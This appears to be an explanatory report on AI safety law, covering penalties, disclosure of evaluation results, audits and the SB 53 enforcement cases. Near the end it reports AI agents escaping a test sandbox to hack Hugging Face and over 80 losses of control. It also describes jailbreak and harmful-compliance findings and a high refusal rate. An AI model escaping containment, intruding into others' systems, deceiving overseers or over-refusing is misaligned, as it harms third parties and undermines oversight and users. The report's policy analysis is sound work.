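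A false statement is often easier to prove than a failure to disclose. The air-conditioner importer Royal Sovereign told the commission that it knew of two fires when it knew of at least 16. The company paid a civil penalty of about $16 million, the statutory maximum, then pleaded guilty to wilfully failing to report. According to Mondaq's *Criminal Sentencing In Royal Sovereign Case Underscores Staggering Consequences* (2026), a court fined it a further $8 million in April 2026, and the false figure made the criminal charge possible.

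### Prison terms for building superintelligence

The harshest penalties that members of Congress have proposed for AI are for a different kind of conduct. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, which it defines as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had set safety rules (*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Los Angeles Times, 2026).

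Under the proposed Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, people who violated or tried to evade its pauses and prohibitions could go to prison for up to 20 years. The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office compares this with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which Common Dreams describes as losing the right to do business.

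The ban would punish a developer for building a forbidden system, even a carefully tested one, but not for skipping a test on a permitted system. Once the pause ended, however, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, and the new department could refuse to approve an untested one. Deploying without approval would break the law, though the sponsors' summary ties the prison terms to the pauses and prohibitions and does not mention skipped tests.

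The bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the new one. It would also be difficult to enforce without testing, since a prosecutor would need to show that a system had exceeded the legal limit.

### Scapegoats, caution and silence

The best argument for punishing officers is that prison can deter them when fines don't, such as when a start-up has few assets or a company expects to gain a decisive lead. A company may also be able to reimburse an executive for a fine, but it can't serve a prison sentence in the executive's place.

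There is little evidence of how much prosecuting executives deters others. In the Gree case, prosecutors asked for as long as ten years each, arguing that a small agency cannot police every company and that a maximum sentence would warn others. Courthouse News' *California executives sent to prison for selling dangerous dehumidifiers* (2025) reports that the judge thought executives would learn from their lawyers that they could face more than a fine. If she was right, a credible risk of prison matters more than the length of the sentence. That risk had been remote. Congress authorised such charges in 2008, and the first conviction came 15 years later, more than a decade after the conduct.

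The case also shows how blame can fall unevenly. Loh's lawyer said the Chinese parent had pressed his client to delay the recall, then obtained a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors suspend charges while a company meets certain conditions. The prosecutor replied that it was practically impossible to prosecute people living in China. The jury convicted Loh and Chu for their own actions, but others who may have shared the blame were out of prosecutors' reach.

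An AI company could make a compliance manager the scapegoat by having them sign the test reports while the chief executive sets the launch date. Liability should therefore fall on whoever had the power to stop the release, regardless of who signed the reports. An officer who objected in writing but was overruled should have a defence.

Personal liability can also make officers too cautious, because they risk prison while shareholders receive most of the profit from a launch. An officer might hold back a useful model for months over a trivial doubt, or send the regulator far too many minor results. Careful people might refuse to run safety teams. These dangers are greatest under a rule like the one in *Park*, where an officer can be guilty without knowing of the breach. They are much smaller if prosecutors have to prove that the officer knowingly ordered the release or hid the result, because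 an officer can avoid that offence by waiting for the test or sending in the report. Prosecutors should have to prove at least that much before an officer can be imprisoned for an AI testing offence.

Requiring proof of knowledge also gives executives more reason to avoid written warnings. The Gree prosecutors relied on emails, a presentation and a lawyer's warning, and other executives could conclude that they should put less in writing. An AI safety team that stops writing "this model may be dangerous" will find it harder to persuade anyone to delay a launch. Requiring a company to prove reasonable care creates the opposite incentive, because the company needs records of its tests and of how it responded to bad results. A legislature could strengthen that incentive by requiring developers to keep test records and by protecting employees who write warnings. It could also bar prosecution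 of officers for withholding a bad result if they promptly report it to the regulator, so that a frank internal report would create legal risk only for those who withheld it.

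## Making developers share evaluation results

A law that requires developers to share evaluation results has to specify who receives which details. If a developer finds a prompt that gets its model to plan an attack on a water company's computers, a regulator could use that result to decide whether the model should stay on sale. Rival developers would want the prompt itself, to test their own models. The water company's customers have good reason to know about the weakness, but publishing the prompt would help attackers.

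### Sharing with a regulator

A regulator that receives full results can ask for more tests, compare developers and, if it has the power, stop a release. It can also keep dangerous details and trade secrets confidential, although a government archive of every developer's worst findings would attract spies.

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), those who receive a report may not be able to act on it. The Forum also wants lawmakers to keep voluntary sharing separate from compulsory incident reports. It argues that companies would share less if telling each other about a flaw triggered a duty to report it to the government. This argument is plausible, even though the Forum's members have an interest in making it because they would have to file those reports.

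In the United States, a company has little legal basis for withholding bad evaluation results on the grounds that they would incriminate it, because the constitutional privilege against self-incrimination does not cover corporations. The privilege does cover individuals, so an engineer could still refuse to answer questions about her own crime.

To avoid discouraging developers from looking for dangers, a legislature could promise that prosecutors won't use a promptly reported result to show that the developer was careless before it found the danger. The developer would still be liable if it then released the model without dealing with the problem.

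### Sharing with rivals

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's models. Each relaxed some of its filters to allow the tests, and both published their findings on 27 August.

Anthropic's *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often cooperated with harmful requests from simulated users, including help with planning terrorist attacks and shopping for nuclear materials on the dark web. A simple direct request was usually enough. OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models overall. OpenAI (2025) found that Anthropic's Claude models obeyed their operator's instructions well when a user tried to override them, but were easier to jailbreak than o3 and o4-mini. On tests of whether models make up facts,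 the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time.

Rival developers can be useful testers because they think of different tests. Bowman and colleagues say no single team can explore every worthwhile scenario, and OpenAI valued the unusual scenarios that Anthropic tried.

The exercise tested models only after their public release, so customers had already been exposed to any danger it found. It did not include GPT-5, which was not yet available. Anthropic's tools didn't work with o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model at the time, and Anthropic couldn't use tests that require access to a model's private reasoning. Both companies tested the models without all the protections in their consumer products, and both warned against exact comparisons. They mostly examined what the models were inclined to do, and paid much less attention to whether the models could give expert help with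 a weapon. Neither company is obliged to repeat the exercise.

In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum (Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed a more permanent agreement to share safety information. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories of information: flaws such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to break into a model, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes, including evaluating models and improving safeguards.

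By February 2026, members of the Frontier Model Forum had used their information-sharing agreement to exchange vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and to develop evaluation datasets for prompts with both harmless and harmful uses, according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The update doesn't give the number of items or identify which company supplied them, so a member could be receiving much more than it shares. An online comment, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, notes that the full agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether or how anyone enforces it. Developers outside the Forum, such as xAI and the Chinese companies, took no part in the first year of sharing, although the Forum plans to try it with other frontier companies.

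Competition law is an obstacle to this kind of sharing. Engineers comparing jailbreaks could easily let slip a release date or a price, and a joint decision to delay a launch could look like a cartel even if the motive was safety. The Forum has set up legal and technical procedures to comply with antitrust law and protect intellectual property. A statute could remove much of the remaining doubt by listing the test methods and findings that developers must share and excluding prices, customers and launch plans. It would have to deal separately with agreements to delay, since they affect customers much more directly than exchanging jailbreaks does.

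### Sharing with the public

Publishing evaluation results lets customers, investors and independent researchers judge a developer for themselves, and it doesn't depend on an official having the time or courage to act. It is also the riskiest way to share results. California already lets developers redact dangerous details, but an official should check the redactions against the full version.

Published numbers are also easy to misread. A 70% refusal rate might mean that a model is admirably cautious or nearly useless, and OpenAI thought it meant a bit of both. Safety tests are deliberately difficult, so a company that publishes results from hard tests can look worse than one that uses easy tests.

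### Why a duty to disclose can reduce testing

Economists have found a less obvious problem with compulsory publication. Suppose a model is equally likely to be safe or flawed, and its developer can test it privately for free. Customers will pay a total of $100 million for a model they know is safe, $20 million for one they know is flawed, and $60 million if they don't know which it is.

If there is no duty to disclose, a developer has nothing to lose by testing. It can publish a good result and earn $100 million, or withhold a bad one. Customers realise this, so they conclude that a silent developer is hiding a bad result and offer it only $20 million. Every developer therefore tests, and customers learn which models are flawed.

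If the law requires developers to publish whatever they find and everyone obeys, customers can safely assume that a developer that publishes nothing hasn't tested, so they pay it $60 million. A developer that tests is equally likely to receive $100 million or $20 million, an average of $60 million. If the test costs anything, the developer is better off not running it. *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) describes as paradoxical the result that a seller will fail to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory.

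In reality, testing costs money and customers can't tell why a developer is silent. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) presents a model that includes both problems. To illustrate, suppose there are six developers. Four can test for $5 million each, but the other two would have to spend $50 million because they have no laboratory or testing staff.

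Without a duty to disclose, the four test their models. On average, two find that their models are safe and say so, while two find flaws and keep quiet. The silent group is then two flawed models worth $20 million each and two untested ones worth an average of $60 million each, so customers pay each silent developer $40 million. A developer that tests receives either $100 million or $40 million, an average of $70 million. After the cost of the test, that leaves $65 million, compared with $40 million for not testing. Testing isn't worthwhile for the two developers that would have to spend $50 million on it.

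With a duty to disclose, silence is worth $60 million again, and testing brings in $55 million after costs. Nobody tests.

| | No duty to disclose | Duty to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Developers that test | 4 of 6 | None |
| Safe models that customers learn about | 2 | None |
| Flawed models that customers learn about | None | None |

The duty to share evaluation results was supposed to reveal the flawed models, but it reveals none of them, and customers also no longer learn that two of the models are safe.

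The example exaggerates the effect. In Polinsky and Shavell's full model, a firm can adjust its price once it knows how risky its product is, so a disclosure duty reduces the value of testing but does not eliminate it. They conclude that either voluntary or compulsory disclosure can be better for society. Shavell had earlier been more favourable to compulsory disclosure. *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell 1994) reaches the main conclusion that compulsory disclosure is desirable for sellers, because voluntary disclosure encourages them to spend too much on acquiring information. A test that helps one company win sales from another may be worth little to anyone else. But *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* finds that compulsory disclosure is no longer ideal if owners know more than buyers even before investigating. AI developers usually do, because they have tested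 earlier versions of the same model.

A developer that can repair what it finds also has a better reason to test. If $20 million would make a flawed model safe, a developer that tested under a duty to disclose would earn $100 million from a safe model or $80 million from a repaired one, and would be willing to spend $5 million on the test. The duty therefore most discourages tests for dangers that a developer can't fix cheaply. Dangerous knowledge of biology may be one of these, if removing it would also make the model worse at medicine.

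There is some evidence that organisations avoid unwelcome knowledge. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts behind formal compliance in Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster. This shows that people in a dangerous industry may choose not to look, but it does not show that a duty to disclose was the reason.

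### Adding liability, or a duty to test

Polinsky and Shavell also asked what happens if firms have to pay for the harm their products cause. Under a negligence rule, the answer is much the same as before, because a firm that takes proper care owes nothing. Its customers still bear the harm, so they still want to know about the risk.

Under strict liability in tort, a duty to disclose no longer discourages testing. Suppose the flawed model is worth $80 million less because customers expect it to cause them $80 million of harm. If the developer must compensate them in full, they will pay $100 million whether the model is flawed or not, and the developer of a flawed model will keep $20 million after paying damages. The developer therefore earns the same whether or not it discloses the flaw, and it still wants to know the risk in order to set its price.

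This result depends on full compensation, which a company can't provide for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns. The model also covers only harm to customers. When strangers are at risk, a developer is more likely to avoid a test because a bad result could lead a regulator to delay the launch.

A duty to test is the more direct remedy. If all six developers have to test, none can earn $60 million by staying ignorant, and a duty to disclose would reveal, on average, three safe models and three flawed ones. Polinsky and Shavell accept that disclosure should be compulsory if the government can perfectly regulate how firms gather information, but they doubt that it can, because regulators know too little. For example, American rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one, and mattress makers to test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes but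 not the toxicity of the smoke.

A testing duty for AI would have similar gaps. A developer might run the compulsory bioweapons test but skip an optional test for deception, because it would have to publish the result. One solution is to require developers to publish a summary of every compulsory test and let them report optional tests to the regulator in confidence. They would still have to disclose a serious danger in some form, so this would reduce the disincentive to run optional tests without removing it.

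A model by the economist Herresthal offers some support for giving developers some privacy in testing. In the model, the person deciding whether to keep a product has a higher safety standard than the person testing it. If their standards differ enough, letting the tester work in secret and choose what to disclose can leave both better off than open testing. If their standards differ only a little, secrecy helps the tester but hurts the decision maker. A regulator much stricter than the industry might therefore learn more from optional tests if it doesn't insist on seeing every one, but it would be hard to know whether the gap in standards was large enough.

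### Making users of safety data pay

A law that requires tests can also decide who pays when one company relies on another's tests. The US pesticide statute, the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA), does this. A company must register a pesticide with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and registration requires a large amount of expensive scientific data. A later company that wants to sell a similar product can cite the first company's studies instead of repeating them, but it must pay to do so.

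For ten years after the EPA first registers a new pesticide, anyone else who wants to use the supporting data needs the original company's written permission, according to omb.report's copy of *7 U.S.C. 136a*. After that, a newcomer can use the data without permission, but until fifteen years after the data were submitted, it must offer to pay and send the EPA proof of the offer, according to the version on govinfo. If the companies can't agree on a price, an arbitrator sets one.

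The EPA can enforce these duties without fines. According to its *Pesticide Registration Manual* (2021), the agency may deny an application or cancel an existing registration if the applicant hasn't met its obligations. Courts can also enforce arbitrators' awards. In a dispute summarised in ELR's *Cheminova A/S v. Griffin L.L.C* (2002), a federal court held that it could enforce an award against a company that had relied on a competitor's data.

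The weak point is that the price is hard to predict. *Think Before You Cite*, a warning to applicants from the law firm Taft, explains that a company may cite a study without knowing what the owner will charge for it. An arbitrator could award the owner a share of what the study cost, or a share of what the company gained by reaching the market years earlier, which might be far more.

The EU's chemicals law, REACH, requires companies that make or import the same chemical to submit their safety data jointly, under the principle "one substance, one registration". Under a 2016 regulation published on EUR-Lex, they must share costs in a fair, transparent and non-discriminatory way, and each company pays only for information it must submit itself. According to AgroPages' *EU clarifies REACH data-sharing principles* (2016), a newcomer can ask for a breakdown of the price.

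The agreements must also adjust each company's share of the cost when another company joins, according to The Rose Sheet's *EC Adopts Reg Clarifying REACH Joint Submission, Data-Sharing Duties* (2016). Suppose three companies have each paid €300,000 towards a €900,000 study. If a fourth joins and they split the cost equally, the newcomer pays €225,000 and the first three each get €75,000 back.

Competition law favours sharing here, because established companies could otherwise keep newcomers out by charging a high price for their data. The Directors' Contact Group's *Fair, Transparent and Non-Discriminatory Cost Sharing in SIEFs*, a recommendation that the 2016 regulation has since replaced, warned that an unfair split of costs might breach REACH, competition law or both.

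### What would carry over to AI

Sharing the cost would solve the earlier problem of the $4 million test that is worth $2 million to each of five developers. If the other four each had to pay a fifth of the cost to use the test, the builder would pay only $0.8 million for something worth $2 million to it. It would then build the test even if it expected no other developer to build one.

However, a chemical is the same substance whoever makes it, so one company's toxicity study also applies to its competitor's product. AI models differ from one another, so a test showing that Claude can't help a novice make a weapon is little evidence of whether Gemini can. An AI version of these laws would have to require payment mainly for methods, such as test questions, simulated computer networks and grading rubrics, and each developer would still have to run the tests on its own model. Some findings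 apply more widely, such as a jailbreak that works on several companies' models.

The closest parallel in AI is companies that build products on the same model. FIFRA has an exemption for formulators, companies that make their products from a registered pesticide they have bought (the EPA's rules for it are on eCFR). A business that buys access to a tested AI model could likewise rely on the developer's results, since the price can include a share of the testing cost. If the business retrains the model, those results may no longer hold.

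An AI test set may be out of date within months, so fifteen years of payment would be far too long. A right to payment for a year or two would probably cover most of its useful life. To stop developers from training on shared questions, an independent body could hold the questions, run them on each developer's model and charge for the service.

Trade secrets would cause disputes, as they did with pesticides. In *Mobay Chemical Corp. v. Costle* (1981), a company challenged the EPA's use of its data to support later applicants' products and the provisions for disclosing some of its secrets. The judge called its complaints "understandable" but refused to intervene. An AI developer that was paid for sharing its results would have less to complain about, but no fee could make up for revealing how its next model works. The duty to share should therefore cover the test but not the model's design.

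The registration system may be the hardest part to copy. Pesticide companies pay for data because they need it to register their products, which they must do before selling them. None of the three state AI laws has a similar approval stage. Until a law requires particular tests, a developer that doesn't want to pay for a competitor's evaluation can do without it.

### Fines for hiding results

A developer that must disclose its results may still hide a bad one and hope nobody finds out. In the example with six developers, a developer earns $40 million by hiding a flaw and $20 million by admitting it, so hiding gains it $20 million. That gain would rise to $40 million if all developers admitted their flaws, because customers would again assume that a silent developer hadn't tested its model and would pay $60 million for it. An expected fine of just over $20 million therefore wouldn't stop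 all hiding. The fine would have to exceed $40 million in expectation, and at that level no developer tests.

In *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, Dahm, González and Porteiro (2018) find that stricter enforcement reduces selective reporting but also discourages companies from gathering information. Better inspections can make hiding more tempting, because the public becomes more confident in a company when inspectors find nothing. Under some conditions, a regulator that raises the chance of detection must therefore also raise the fine, whereas under Becker's rule it could lower the fine. They also show that the best fine may be below the maximum possible.

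These warnings apply when developers must disclose results but don't have to test. If testing is also required, a heavy fine for hiding results can't lead them to skip the required tests, though it might still discourage optional ones.

US law allows large fines for failing to report clinical trial results, but almost nobody pays them. In 2004 the drug company Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx after a trial linked long-term use to heart attacks and strokes, and it later emerged that Merck had failed to warn of the danger earlier. After several such scandals, Congress passed a law in 2007 that requires the organisers of many trials to post their results on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov, normally within a year of completion. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can fine those that don't up to $10,000 a day.

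DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre reported in 2020 that, of 4,209 clinical trials with results due, 41% had met the deadline and 64% had submitted results by the time of the study. Drug companies did better than universities and other non-industry organisers, so a lack of staff or interest may explain many of the failures better than a wish to hide bad news.

Weak enforcement is another likely cause. The campaign group AllTrials, which Dahm and colleagues quote, complained that the FDA rarely used its power to impose fines. The agency sent its first formal notice of non-compliance only in April 2021, more than 13 years after the law passed. At the full rate, the fine for a year's delay would be $3.65 million. If one in a thousand late organisers paid that, the expected penalty would be $3,650, which is probably less than the cost of preparing the report.

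Companies must run trials to get a new drug approved, yet some trial results still go unreported, so a duty to test evidently doesn't ensure publication. An AI law would need someone to check for overdue reports, and an automatic fine soon after the deadline would probably achieve more than a larger one that officials hesitate to impose.

### Withholding safety information as a crime

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes it an offence for a company responsible for self-driving vehicles to withhold safety information from the authorities or give them false safety information. An aggravated offence applies if someone dies or is seriously injured.

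An offence like this avoids one of the main difficulties in prosecuting harm caused by AI. In *Negligence Failures and Negligence Fixes*, written before the Act passed, Giannini and Kwik (2023) compare British, French and Singaporean approaches. They use the term "negligence failures" for cases in which it is hard to identify a person to blame for what an AI system did under the usual tests of awareness, foreseeability and risk-taking. They see much less difficulty with deliberate wrongdoing. If managers hide a test showing that a car misses pedestrians in heavy rain, the prosecutor has to prove what the managers knew and did, but doesn't have to explain why the car's software made its decision.

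The same reasoning would apply to a developer that told a regulator its model had passed a biological test when it had failed, or that left the failure out of a required report. A legislature would need to specify which results count as safety information, because a developer may run thousands of small tests and most failures are trivial. For an aggravated offence, it would also have to decide whether the prosecution must prove that an honest report would have prevented the death. Requiring this proof would be fairer to the developer, but prosecutions would often fail because nobody can be sure what the regulator would have done.

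The British offence also has an approval system behind it. A company must convince the government with evidence that a vehicle can drive itself safely before the vehicle can be authorised as self-driving. Without an approval stage, a similar AI offence would miss developers that never ran the test, as the offence in the Gree case does.

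## How breaches are found and what has been enforced

When developers don't need approval before release, officials see only what a developer publishes or sends them, and a report on a test that never happened can look just like a real one. To find the breach, officials need the developer's records or someone who knows what happened.

### Demanding the records

A large test leaves traces. The developer's computers log when each run started and stopped, contractors send invoices, outside testers have dated accounts, and graders record scores before anyone writes a summary. A skipped test will have no log, a rushed test will have a short one, and if the developer lied about the results, the raw scores will differ from the published ones.

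To get these records, a state attorney general can serve a subpoena, a legal order to produce documents or answer questions. The European Commission can send a request for information. If the documents aren't enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

Investigators have to know what to ask for, and a company can respond slowly or hand over little. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September 2026. Seven weeks later, he alleged in his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the company had answered the office's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office.

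Investigators also can't obtain records that nobody made. A legislature could address this by making a missing test log a breach in itself. The developer would pay to store and search the records, and taxpayers would pay the investigators. The cost of investigators isn't trivial, since the complaint against OpenAI lists eight state lawyers besides Bonta.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has no routine check of this kind. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, is more favourable. It says companies are trusted to design their own safety practices under SB 53, but public bodies can check their claims. It also says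 California must strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

### Auditors and their clients

An auditor can check a developer's records without first suspecting a breach. It is well placed to notice that the developer promised four tests and ran three, or that a published summary left out a bad score. It is less likely to notice that the tests were too easy, unless the law requires it to judge them. A yearly audit can also come too late. If a developer skips a test in February and the auditor arrives in December, customers may already be using the next model.

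The developer pays for the audit, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. Illinois, the only state to require these audits, bars fees that depend on the findings, but the developer still chooses the auditor and could switch auditors the next year. Losing a client could hurt an AI auditor more than an accounting firm with thousands of clients, because the AI auditor might have only half a dozen large developers to work for.

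An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that this problem is serious and that governments can reduce it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied factories that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particulates, when the true figure was 59%.

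For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund, and sent other teams to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant had met a limit, and the plants then cut their pollution. Because the researchers made several changes together, nobody can say which one mattered most.

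A state could copy this by collecting audit fees from developers, choosing the auditors itself, and having a second team rerun a few tests from the saved prompts. Developers then couldn't reward a lenient auditor with more work.

Auditors with no ties to the industry would be harder to find. *Trust but Verify* lists where its contributors went after they worked on it. One writer is now at Anthropic, an adviser is at OpenAI, and another writer has joined the California office that receives reports of serious AI incidents. Such moves are natural in a small field, and they don't mean anyone did biased work. But an auditor who hopes to work for a developer one day has much the same reason to be lenient with it as one who hopes to keep it as a client.

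### Whether inspections change conduct

Government inspectors tend to visit the most dangerous companies, which makes it hard to tell whether inspections improve safety. Workplaces with frequent visits may have more accidents even if every visit helps. Comparing the same workplace before and after a visit can make inspections look more effective than they are. If inspectors come after an unusually bad year, the next year will probably be better even without a visit.

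Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) avoided both problems in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*. California's workplace safety agency had randomly chosen some companies in high-injury industries to inspect. The researchers compared 409 of them with 409 similar companies that the agency could have chosen but didn't. Injury rates at the inspected companies fell by 9.4% relative to the others, and injury costs fell by 26%. The researchers found no sign that inspection reduced employment or sales, or put companies out of business.

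This is good evidence that random inspections can change what companies do. It doesn't show whether managers responded to the inspectors' advice or to the fear of a fine, and the results may not fully apply to AI. An inspector can see that a saw has no guard, but has to search to discover that a developer skipped a test. Workplace injuries are also common enough to count, whereas no study could detect a 9.4% drop in the likelihood of an AI catastrophe. Researchers would have to measure something more frequent, such as the share of promised tests that developers completed.

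AI regulators have the advantage of overseeing few companies. California's agency sampled workplaces because it couldn't inspect them all, but a handful of developers make most frontier models, so an inspector could check the test logs for every major release. If the budget covered only one release in four, and inspectors caught 80% of the skipped tests in the releases they checked, a developer that skipped a test would have a 20% chance of being caught.

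### Employees and watchdogs

An employee may know things that the logs don't contain. If a manager told the testing team to stop when the scores began to look bad, the records might show only a short test, but an engineer who was there can explain why it ended early.

SB 53 protects some of these employees from retaliation and requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to report concerns inside the company. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) explains that late amendments narrowed the group that qualifies. The law covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents. A salesperson who learns that a test never took place would probably have to rely on California's general protection for workers who report lawbreaking.

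Even with legal protection, a whistleblower may lose friends, promotions and valuable shares, and other AI companies may not want to hire someone who reported a rival. An anonymous tip may not stay anonymous for long if only two or three people knew about the skipped test.

Outside watchdogs are funded by donors and work from public documents. They can compare the promises in a developer's safety framework with the report on its latest model. They can't see raw results, so they are unlikely to catch a developer that lies consistently. They are most likely to find a breach when a developer is fairly open and has overlooked a contradiction in its documents, so the most secretive companies may attract the fewest complaints.

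### Paying informants

A reward can make up for some of what a whistleblower loses. Under the US False Claims Act, a person who sues over fraud against the government can keep a share of the money recovered, usually 15% to 30%. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees revealed 41% of the frauds in health care, where the government is a major customer and rewards are often available, but only 14% in other industries. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap.

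Rewards for reporting AI developers would need to come from large fines. Suppose an engineer expects to lose $2 million in pay and shares by reporting a skipped test, and thinks the state has a 50% chance of winning. A 30% share of a $1 million fine is worth $150,000 to her on average, far less than she expects to lose. The same share of a $100 million fine is worth $15 million.

The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a system of private law enforcement called fine-insured bounties. Anyone who proves a violation would collect a bounty, and everyone would have to carry insurance that pays their fines. If the system were applied to AI, a developer could not release a model without a policy covering the fine for skipping a required test.

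The insurance would guarantee payment, so a start-up with few assets could no longer escape the fine by going bankrupt. It would also make carelessness expensive before anyone had caught it. Suppose the fine is $400 million, and the insurer puts the chance of having to pay it at 2% for a developer with good records and 20% for one that refuses to show any. Ignoring the insurer's costs, the first would pay a premium of $8 million and the second $80 million. The insurer would also have more reason than an ordinary auditor to be strict, because it would lose money if it missed something.

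But once the policy is in force, an insurer that discovers a breach stands to lose $400 million if the breach becomes public, so it has a reason to help hide it. Insurers may also refuse to cover such large sums while they have little experience pricing the risk.

Bounties create bad incentives for informants too. An informant who gets a share of a fine that grows daily may wait a month before reporting a skipped test, while customers keep using the model. A hostile employee might sabotage a test to claim the money, or copy secret files as proof. A bounty that started at a fixed amount and shrank with each day of delay would remove the reason to wait, and paying only for evidence handed directly to the regulator would limit leaks. No country has tried fine-insured bounties on AI developers, so these are guesses about how people would behave.

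### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

The first public accusation under SB 53 came from The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies. It alleged that OpenAI broke the law by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, five weeks after the law took effect. The model was the first that OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its own safety framework.

According to the Midas Project, OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards for a model with that rating, in case the model behaved deceptively or worked against its developer. The group said OpenAI had released the model without them. If the group was right, OpenAI had violated SB 53 as well as its framework.

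OpenAI replied that its framework was ambiguously worded. It said it had meant to require those safeguards only when a model combined High cyber capability with the ability to work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex didn't appear to have that second ability. The company had no definitive test for that ability and relied on indirect ones. It said it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

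The attorney general has not announced a case over the release. OpenAI's reading may be right, but a legislature could still discourage vague promises by telling courts to interpret any ambiguity in a framework against the company that wrote it, as courts often do with insurance policies.

### The July 2026 incident and the reporting laws

In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of a supposedly isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to the state's complaint, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of the models only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later. No regulator, auditor or whistleblower helped discover the breach.

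California was the only state with a frontier AI law in force at the time, and the state said the incident didn't meet that law's threshold for a report, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and a person is injured or killed
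- a catastrophic risk leads to actual harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and a person is injured or killed
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe

Nobody reported an injury, and the damage was far below the law's definition of a catastrophe. Only the category for deceptive models might apply. It excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it, but that exclusion might not apply because OpenAI was testing hacking skills. The state would still have to show that the models deceived OpenAI and that the episode revealed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. One could reasonably argue that a model able to escape and attack another company reveals such a risk, but the state apparently didn't accept that argument.

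SB 53's author, Scott Wiener, thinks the governor should have signed his stricter earlier bill, SB 1047, Pho reports. OpenAI also wants SB 53 strengthened to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another company's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. That nearly describes the July incident, which suggests that OpenAI also thinks the current law has a gap.

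### California's suit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Bonta announced a formal investigation of the incident in August, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November he sued OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. The suit also names 100 "Does", placeholders for defendants the state may identify later.

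The complaint's main factual claim is that the attack was foreseeable. It alleges that OpenAI knew its models could be destructive and deceptive, removed their safeguards for testing, and put them in an environment with exploitable flaws. It also alleges that, in the weeks before the attack, the company ignored or missed signs that its AI agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's computers.

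The state also says the attack was part of a pattern. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that these are incidents the company reported, not confirmed cyberattacks, and that some may have been minor.

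California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state says OpenAI told the public that it tested its models in secure, constantly monitored environments, while it was breaking its own policies and continuing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. The state also says the agents' access to other organisations' systems violated the law.

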